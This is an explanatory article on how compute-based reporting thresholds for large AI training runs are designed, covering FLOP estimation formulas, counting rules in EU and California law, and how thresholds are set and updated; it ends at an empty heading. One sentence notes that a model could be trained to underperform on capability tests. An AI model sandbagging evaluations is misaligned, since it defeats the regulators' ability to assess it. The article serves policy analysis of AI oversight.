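# How compute-based reporting rules for large AI training runs are designed

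## Why governments use training compute to decide who must report

A compute-based reporting rule requires a company to tell a government about any AI training run that uses, or will use, more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set it at 10^26. Governments use these thresholds as a proxy for how much harm a new model could do, which they cannot easily measure. Companies have made their models more capable largely by using more computation to train them, and computation on that scale takes planning and leaves records.

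### What a training run is and how its size is counted

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and the model's output is meaningless. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction of the next word was from the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. A training run is one such process from beginning to end. Developers call the long first stage pre-training. They usually then adjust the model further, in stages called post-training, so that it follows instructions or works through problems in steps.

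One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP/s means operations per second and describes how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

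That example assumes that chips run at their rated speed. In practice they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the share of peak speed that a job achieves is called its utilisation. A cluster is a group of chips with fast connections between them so that they can work on one job. A cluster of 100,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, delivers 4×10^19 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run passes 10^25 FLOP in just under three days and 10^26 in about 29.

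A limit in FLOP applies to a training run, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine, whatever its owner does with it. The American order included both, with the FLOP/s limit applying to large clusters.

### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text it did not see in training. More compute allows for more parameters and more training data, and loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. Capability, meaning the tasks a model can carry out, improves less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, before performance jumped well above chance at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing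 scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Even if they are right, a nearly correct sum is of little use, so regulators still have to expect some useful capabilities to appear unexpectedly.

Compute seems to explain more of the difference between models at the frontier than across models as a whole. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. They estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to roughly 69%. Compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores across the whole sample, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier.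 The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5.

That split suits a reporting rule, which is meant to cover the largest runs and has little need to rank the small ones. However, the frontier figure relies on the scores of two leading models, and the data stop in early 2025. Mertens and colleagues also found that a single firm can train two models whose compute efficiency differs more than 40-fold.

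Training compute is probably a better guide to the best performance a model could reach than to how well a particular model performs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger pre-trained model can score below a smaller one, but the best score developers reach after post-training rises consistently with pre-training compute. That upper limit is more useful to a government trying to estimate what a model might become.

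### The case for compute as a first filter

A regulator has limited staff and many models to review, most of which pose no large-scale danger. Heim and Koessler argue that it therefore needs an easy first test to set most of them aside, and that training compute is currently the best candidate. One reason is that compute correlates with capability. Another is that compute is a single number, which a developer can calculate from the model's design or from records of hardware use, whereas the quality of training data, for instance, has no agreed unit.

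Training compute suits a reporting rule largely because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, once it has settled on the size of the model and the amount of data. Developers have good reason to make this estimate, since they must book tens of thousands of chips and find the money for them. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, because a company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without looking at the model's design or its data.

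Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily cut compute deliberately without getting a weaker model, and that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. They estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and $7 million at 10^25, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At the same rental price and 40% utilisation, a 10^26 run on the example cluster would cost about $125 million, so on either estimate a developer would not undertake a run of that size by accident.

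The claim that outsiders can check training compute needs the most qualification. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing regimes it examined all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of confirming them. A well-designed rule could make compute verifiable, but these regimes do not yet do so.

Most alternatives to training compute cannot be measured early enough. Tests of a model's capabilities are closer to what regulators want to know, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Their results also change with the wording of the questions, and a developer could train a model to underperform on them. Effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for improvements in algorithms, has no agreed method of calculation. The number of users is unknown until release. If the purpose is to learn of a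 run early, these problems make a nearly decisive case for raw compute, despite its other faults.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which are unrelated to the number of operations in training. A small model that specialises in biology may be dangerous, while a huge model may turn out to be harmless.

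They therefore conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and final the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold should bring a model to the government's attention and lead to tests and a risk assessment, whose results should decide which safeguards apply. They allow a few precautions from the outset, such as protecting the model against theft, provided that the developer can drop them if the tests show no need. Other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and fully assesses the ecological risk only if it does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as separate tools with different functions.

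The argument that a compute threshold serves as a filter is strongest against the complaint that it catches harmless models, because an unnecessary report is a small burden. It is weaker against the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because a filter can't help with those trained using less compute than the threshold. That second concern has grown. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy becoming unreliable, because reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering now matter more than they did.

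### Reports, notifications and licences

The same compute threshold can trigger three legal duties. A reporting duty requires the developer to give the government information about a training run, possibly after the run has ended. A notification duty requires that report before training starts, but the developer can begin without waiting for a reply. A licensing duty requires the developer to get the government's permission before proceeding.

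*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes mandatory reporting as one way for regulators to see what an industry is doing, and compares it with the annual and quarterly accounts that US securities law requires of companies. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. Drug makers, for example, need approval before they sell, and in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches what a similar system for AI might look like, with a hypothetical federal agency overseeing a model in five phases, from the first idea to the period after release. Some proposals combine reporting duties with licensing. A 2024 US bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register in advance and developers of higher-compute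 models to get a permit before training.

Proportionality weighs against basing licensing decisions on compute alone. Requiring a harmless project to notify the government creates some unnecessary paperwork, but refusing it a licence stops work that its developer may have spent a hundred million dollars preparing.

A notification gives the government no power to stop a developer, so its value depends on how officials use the advance notice. They can use it to prepare tests. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that if an evaluation takes four weeks to set up, the notice has to arrive at least four weeks before the model is complete. Officials can also ask about security, including who will have access to the file of trained parameters. Anyone who steals a copy of that file has the model, and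 the file exists before any public release, so these questions are more useful before the run than after it.

Early notice can also alert officials to a developer they didn't know about. Several leading companies have voluntarily promised the American government that they will report on their systems' capabilities and limitations, as *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes. Those promises cover only the companies that made them, while a threshold applies to any company within the law's reach that assembles enough chips, even if officials have never heard of it.

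Early notice comes before there is a finished model to test, so Erben and colleagues caution that the information may be of limited use for judging risk. They suggest asking instead for the planned duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design, so that the regulator can recalculate the total training compute.

### Who can report, and what a rule has to settle

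Both the developer and the compute provider can tell a government about a training run. The developer plans the run, so it is the first to know the intended total compute, the design and the purpose. The compute provider, a company that gives others access to AI chips, usually through the cloud, bills by the chip-hour. It therefore knows how many chips a customer has hired and for how long, and can estimate the number of operations performed. It may also have a duty to establish who the customer is, which banks call a know-your-customer check. A government can compare the two accounts when both parties report, but if a developer trains on its own chips, there is no separate provider and the developer is the only source.

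Every rule of this kind must specify which quantity it counts, what level triggers the duty to report, who must report, and when. Suppose a developer rents the example cluster for 30 days, spending 28 on pre-training and two on post-training, for a total of about 1.04×10^26 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the run is covered if the rule counts both stages, but not if it counts only pre-training, which uses 9.7×10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the run is covered from the third day under either method of counting. The developer could report this before the run began, while the provider could report how many chips it had rented out but perhaps not what they were for. Depending on when the rule requires a report, the government learns of the run before it begins, while it is under way, or after the model exists.

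## What is counted as training compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a short calculation based on either the hardware or the model's design. Deciding which activities to include in the total is harder, because the developer also uses compute to run experiments, generate data and improve a model after its release.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware method multiplies four quantities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, give the formula as

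C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U is the utilisation. For the example cluster, N × H × U comes to 4×10^19 FLOP/s, or 3.46×10^24 FLOP a day, so it reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2.9 days and 10^26 in 29. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

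The model method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words into which software divides the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations. A model with 500 billion parameters and 32 trillion training tokens therefore needs 9.6×10^25 FLOP, which the example cluster would perform in just under 28 days. A token counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a small model went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

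The Commission offers this formula only for some dense language models, meaning models that use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a small part of the network. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them on each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its training compute 20-fold.

The better method depends on the purpose. In its brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the model method as more precise and often preferable, but accepts the hardware method for a first assessment. In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures, because a wide gap between them would suggest that the developer had made a mistake or hidden something.

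The two figures can also differ for legitimate reasons. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The Commission and the Forum both exclude this recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's capability, but the chips still perform it. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six to eight operations per parameter per token, so a hardware estimate that includes the repeated pass is a third too high.

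Number formats cause a similar problem. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but an H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format used for the 10^15 figure. If the example cluster did all its work in 8 bits at the same utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. An official who knew only the number of chips and the dates could misjudge the run's compute by a factor of two.

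### What a developer knows before the run, and how accurate it must be

Before training starts, the developer has normally fixed every input to the two formulas except utilisation and run length, which it forecasts from earlier runs and short trials. The example cluster would need 39 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

If the model and data stay the same, poor utilisation makes a training run take longer but doesn't change the number of operations it needs. An advance estimate is therefore safer with the model method, which uses the number of parameters and tokens. A compute provider usually doesn't know those numbers, so it has to guess the utilisation.

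The developer knows only after training how many tokens the model processed, how much time the cluster lost to faults, and how much compute post-training took. Post-training compute is the hardest of these to forecast, since a developer may extend post-training for as long as the model keeps improving.

The Commission nevertheless expects developers to estimate the cumulative total before the main pre-training run begins. They can use any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the reported estimate. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on the example cluster, 30% is almost nine days of work. A developer could estimate 8×10^24 FLOP, within the allowed error, for a model that used 1.04×10^25 and so crossed the European threshold. The Commission therefore tells developers whose estimate is below the threshold to keep tracking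 their compute during and after training.

The Forum's own tolerance, which is narrower in scope, lets a developer leave out minor parts of the calculation, such as the operations that normalise values between layers, if all the omissions together change the total by less than 5%.

These rules appear to be unchanged since the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), carries the July 2025 date, and in late August 2026 the Commission's Swedish version still described the duties as about to start on 2 August 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, including the indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP above which a model counts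 as general-purpose. The bulletin's July date is probably a typo for 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has said it will revise them when experience or technology requires.

### Which activities go into the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties, the developer must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues recommend a default closer to the first definition. Developers would count everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in a deployed model, with exclusions allowed only under stated criteria. Their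 study does not represent the Joint Research Centre's official position.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the largest models, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute from the original training run counts toward this threshold, as does compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Suppose a developer uses the example cluster for 37 days on one project, at a constant 40% utilisation. The table shows how each body would treat the work.

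| Activity | Days | FLOP | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 24 | 8.3×10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1.4×10^25 | Yes | No specific rule | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 | 0.7×10^25 | Yes | No specific rule | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 6 | 2.1×10^25 | No | No, for discarded versions | Not mentioned |
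| Testing the finished model | 1 | 0.3×10^25 | No | No specific rule | Not mentioned |

The activities named in SB 53 total 9.7×10^25 FLOP, just under the law's threshold of 10^26. The Commission's method gives 1.04×10^26 FLOP, and the cluster performed 1.28×10^26 FLOP in total. Whether this developer has a model above 10^26 therefore depends on whether the two days spent generating data are counted, and SB 53's definition does not mention data generation.

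In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The simple formula of six operations per parameter per token is inaccurate here because producing a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, and many attempts never lead to an update. If a model with 500 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from half of them, generation takes 5×10^24 FLOP and learning takes 7.5×10^24, so a count limited to the learning step would omit 40% of the compute.

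The Commission's annex does not name these attempts, but its general rule that everything contributing to capability counts seems to include them. The annex excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts.

Whether a rule counts post-training compute matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to post-training. They add that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen such a shift. At a 20% share, a model that uses 8×10^25 FLOP in pre-training uses 10^26 in total. If the share rises to half, a rule that sets its threshold at 10^26 but counts only pre-training will miss every model with a total below 2×10^26, which doubles its effective threshold.

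It is hard to say how far this has already gone. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had published details of its compute allocation, and one model from early 2025 is weak evidence of current practice. It is safer to count reinforcement learning from the start, as the Commission and SB 53 do. This makes early reporting harder, because a developer may now cross the threshold in a stage it has not fully planned when pre-training begins.

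Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data if the data are not publicly accessible, including the compute for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

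Generating training data and keeping only the best of it can take more compute than the training itself. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^25 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, which alone equals the European threshold. Training a model of the same size on the best trillion of those tokens takes only 3×10^24 FLOP.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. This is reasonable for text collected from the web, but as the exemption is worded, a developer could also lower its total by publishing a data set it generated itself.

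**Failed and experimental runs.** The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research or a failed attempt to produce useful data. The Forum similarly excludes discarded branches because the final model contains no information from them. Erben and colleagues' default focuses on deployed models, which also suggests excluding failed and experimental runs.

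Excluding the compute used in failed experiments seems right for estimating what one model can do, because those experiments do not make the finished model more dangerous. The exclusion is less convincing if the government also wants to know how much research a company is doing. It is also little help for reports made before training, because a developer cannot know in advance that a run will fail.

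In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The Commission requires the developer to count the compute used to train the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Under the rule on synthetic data, the developer apparently must also count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that this kind of reuse could cut the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten, and propose that regulators account for the saving when they calculate the total. On that upper estimate, a student trained with 2×10^24 FLOP might match a model trained from scratch with 2×10^25, yet only the second would cross the European threshold. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure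 such savings. An adjustment of that size would also turn a count of operations into a judgement about capability, which a compute threshold should avoid. Still, the omission is the largest gap in the Commission's list, since distillation is a common way to make cheaper models.

If a developer merges several models or starts training from existing parameters, the Commission requires it to include the compute used to produce those models or parameters. The Forum treats components as one model if they are trained together, even if they were first trained separately. A chat model and a separate safety filter therefore count as two models.

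None of these counts includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this compute can usually substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. They want regulators to take this compute into account, but a developer cannot measure a model's future use before training it.

### Changes after the first training run

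Developers often keep improving a model through fine-tuning for months after release. The American executive order left it unclear whether this fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, around 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute, and they recommended counting it above 15%. With such a cut-off, developers would not have to record small adjustments, but repeated rounds of 10% would also go uncounted unless the rule added them together.

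The Commission avoids the problem by counting everything the same company does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of that model's life. A model released at 9×10^24 FLOP would cross the European threshold if its developer used a further 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it. The legal basis is slightly awkward because the AI Act's explanatory text describes cumulative compute as covering activities "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission asks developers to track it throughout the model's life.

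The Forum is more concerned with the number of reports. Because one pre-trained model may have many fine-tuned variants, the Forum proposes that the developer report only the best variant in each fixed period, such as every six months.

When another company modifies the model, the Commission normally treats that company as responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. For the model in the table, a third is about 3.5×10^25 FLOP, or ten days on the example cluster.

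A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model in the systemic-risk class, that is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which the example cluster performs in 23 hours. The same modification could therefore subject the company to full duties or none, depending on whether the original developer has disclosed its training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to qualify.

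California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The state's SB 53 has no separate threshold for developers who modify existing models. It applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that makes a modest change to someone else's very large model is not covered.

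### A run, a model, a cluster or a company

All these rules count compute per run or per model. A single run is the easiest unit to record because it has a start, an end and a set of chips. But a developer could split a run by stopping at 9×10^25 FLOP, saving the parameters and starting a second run from the saved file, keeping each run below 10^26. Erben and colleagues note that separate runs are also becoming harder to distinguish, as developers train in several stages or continuously.

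Counting compute over a model's whole life closes that gap, because the compute from the second run is added to that from the first. This method requires a definition of "the same model", and because the total can only rise, a model that has crossed the threshold stays above it. It is still the best available unit for a rule meant to identify powerful models.

A cluster's capacity is easier to establish than the compute used in a training run. It depends on the number and type of chips, which can be counted before any training starts, and a rule can use peak speed without estimating utilisation. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or it could be used all year to answer customers' queries. Officials can use capacity to identify where a large run could take place, but not whether one has. A capacity threshold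 can also miss a developer that spreads its work over several smaller sites.

The broadest measure covers all the compute a company uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a method of accounting for it. The method is meant to let outsiders check whether companies have slowed their work on more capable AI, so it measures the share of compute going to that work and sets no threshold for a single model.

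Under one method, a company keeps a database of every job on its chips, measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one AI chip. Each entry records the type of chip and the time. Entries for research also record the owner, the code and the data sets, while entries for customer use record the account, the model and the number of tokens. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much of its hardware stood idle. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate work that makes models more capable from work that does not. Any work that improves capabilities goes into the first group, even if it also improves safety.

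The company publishes the resulting shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects it placed in the second group, and an outside auditor checks the whole disclosure. In a hypothetical example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

This method includes most of the compute that a per-model count leaves out, such as compute used for failed runs, experiments and training teacher models. It also avoids the question of when one model ends and another begins. However, it requires classifying which work counts as capabilities work, a term Dean and Larsen acknowledge they cannot crisply define. The evasions that worry them most include misclassifying such work and using outside compute that never enters the database. They consider the basic method too weak to verify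 a slowdown, but claim that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

An error of 6% would be good for a company-wide total, and much smaller than the Commission's 30% for one model, but it is less adequate for finding a single run. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the 6% applies to that total, about 20 million of those hours could be misclassified, and in seven weeks the misclassified hours would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

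## Where the threshold is set

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objected that no policy using a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations had explained why it chose that level over a higher or lower one. The criticism was fair, and later work offers factors to weigh rather than a formula. The choice depends on which models the government wants to know about, how much compliance costs the developer, and how many models officials can handle.

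### Which models the number should catch

Heim and Koessler sort possible thresholds by how they relate to the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day, which they placed at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A threshold at the bottom of that range covered the largest existing models, some of which already showed warning signs of dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10^26 or more covered only future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. One between 10^24 and 10^25 would have given a wide safety margin but required many reports about harmless models. The EU chose to cover the existing frontier, while the American executive order covered only models beyond it.

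These ranges go out of date quickly. If training compute has kept growing by a factor of four to five each year, the 2024 ranges should now be roughly 20 to 40 times higher, and 10^26 FLOP would be ordinary for a leading model.

Regulators also have to allow for post-training, because people use the finished system rather than the pre-trained model. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and co-authors report that current post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest a safety buffer, as do Heim and Koessler. If regulators thought danger began at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, they could set the threshold at 10^25, so that better post-training would not make an unreported model dangerous.

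Pistillo and co-authors say that the cost of compliance should also influence where the threshold is set, but they give no figures for it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. If tests and paperwork cost $1 million (an invented figure), they would add 14% to the chip bill at 10^25 and 1.4% at 10^26. A notification alone should cost far less, since the developer has already worked out most of what goes into it.

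Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 mainly because the regulator's capacity is limited. They want compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because each assessment requires scarce technical staff. That argument is stronger for evaluations than for reports. A small office could read a hundred notifications a year, about two a week, but testing a hundred models properly would take a large agency. A government could therefore set a lower threshold for reports than for its own tests.

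### How many models a fixed number will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They project the total compute that developers will spend on training each year, divide it among models of different sizes based on how it was divided in past years, and count the models above each threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, the forecast is a range.

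One forecast puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at 103 to 306, with a median of 165, and the number above 10^26 FLOP at 45 to 148, with a median of 81. The number of new models exceeding these thresholds is also expected to rise each year. A relative threshold gives a much steadier count. If the rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

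In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP, a few more with estimates above it, and perhaps a handful of others. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. To reach their median forecast for the end of 2028, about three new models would have to pass 10^25 FLOP each month.

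Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 would have cut the number of covered models from 30 to two. By the end of 2028, on the median forecast, the same change would only halve the number of covered models. At four- to five-fold annual growth, the compute used in the largest runs increases tenfold in about a year and a half, so a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets roughly that much growth.

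Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether the forecast is on track. The counts from April 2025 are too early to test it, and there appear to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. Erben and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. An agency that received reports would have the count, which is a modest argument for setting the first threshold low and raising it once the reports come in.

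### Ways to keep the number current

A fixed threshold is the easiest kind for a developer to plan around. The growth just described can make it outdated, so most rules that use one also let an official change it.

The law can set a schedule for changing the threshold or leave the timing open. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check the threshold at least every couple of months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how far algorithms have improved. Training compute roughly doubles in six months, so the regulator has to set a threshold that will still make sense just before the next review. A training run typically takes two to six months, so Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish the likely range of future thresholds so that developers don't find the rules changing mid-run. They lean towards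 a permanent expert body that could act between reviews if a breakthrough made the threshold obsolete.

Law-making can be slow even when everyone agrees on the change. Pistillo and co-authors suggest that the US Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold first and take public comments afterwards. They also cite a survey which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years". A requirement to update "as needed" is probably too weak for a threshold that goes out of date in months.

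A relative threshold moves automatically with the largest known training run. Suppose that run used 2×10^26 FLOP and the rule covers anything within a factor of ten, so the threshold is 2×10^25. A developer planning a run of 3×10^25 has to report it. If a rival then completes a run of 5×10^26, the threshold rises to 5×10^25 and the developer no longer has to report. The developer may not know in advance whether its run will be covered, and if the rival keeps its figure secret, the regulator doesn't know either. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. The regulator could reduce both problems by publishing a number on fixed dates, based on the general trend in large runs rather than on a single run.

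Hooker proposes a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year. This also adjusts automatically, but it depends on how many small models people release. If the rule covers the top 5% and hobbyists publish enough small models to double the number of releases, the number of covered models also doubles, although nothing has changed at the frontier.

### Several tiers, or compute with another test

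With several tiers, a developer's duties grow with the size of the run, so light duties can start at a low level, where a mistake does little harm. Tiers can also differ by subject. The American order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this makes sense, since specialised biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models and the link between compute and ability is less well established for these tools. Pistillo and co-authors add that officials may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

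Adding a second test to a compute threshold can narrow the rule, if a model must meet both conditions, or widen it, if either is enough. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute cost over $100 million. On the example cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million once the price of a chip-hour fell from $1.80 to below $1.44, so the effective compute threshold would have risen as chips became cheaper. Limiting coverage this way is sensible if the aim is to spare small firms, but it would exempt models that are no safer than those covered when chips were more expensive.

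Revenue can also serve as a second condition. A developer knows its revenue before training starts, so the rule can require an early report, but a new company with rich investors may have almost no revenue. The number of users is a better sign of how much damage a faulty model could do. EU law considers this number and presumes that a model has a large market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Since a model has no users before release, this test can only bring models under the rule after that.

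A capability test usually extends the rule to more models. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The exact number therefore matters less, because officials can add models that the threshold misses and exempt those it wrongly includes.

### Better algorithms pull the number both ways

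Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Pistillo and co-authors cite research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate a similar gain of 7.5-fold over nearly two and a half years, or about 2.3-fold a year.

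If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 4×10^25 in a year and 1.6×10^25 in two. A regulator that wants to keep covering models with that capability has to lower the threshold to match. But if the largest runs grow four- to five-fold a year, a regulator that wants to keep covering only the leading few models has to raise a 10^26 threshold to between 1.6×10^27 and 2.5×10^27 after two years. The thresholds needed for the two aims would then be at least a hundred times apart.

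Better algorithms and cheaper chips already let more small companies and academics train capable models, and lowering the threshold would bring still more of them under the rule. It may also cover old models that turned out to be harmless, unless the rule exempts anything trained before a certain date. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which the threshold might have to fall. Society may meanwhile learn to defend itself against a given capability, for instance by using AI to find and repair security flaws, which could make a once alarming model tolerable within a few years.

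Some researchers would express the threshold in effective compute, adjusted to the algorithms of a particular year much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a run of 2×10^24 FLOP in 2026 would count as about 3×10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, exceeding a threshold of 10^25 set on that basis. But the adjustment depends on which performance test the regulator chooses, because different tests give different rates of progress.

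Raising the threshold seems right for a rule meant to warn governments of new capabilities, since these tend to appear first in the largest runs. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort and use other laws to deal with capabilities that spread to smaller models. That approach is reasonable if those laws exist.

### Hooker's objection and the replies

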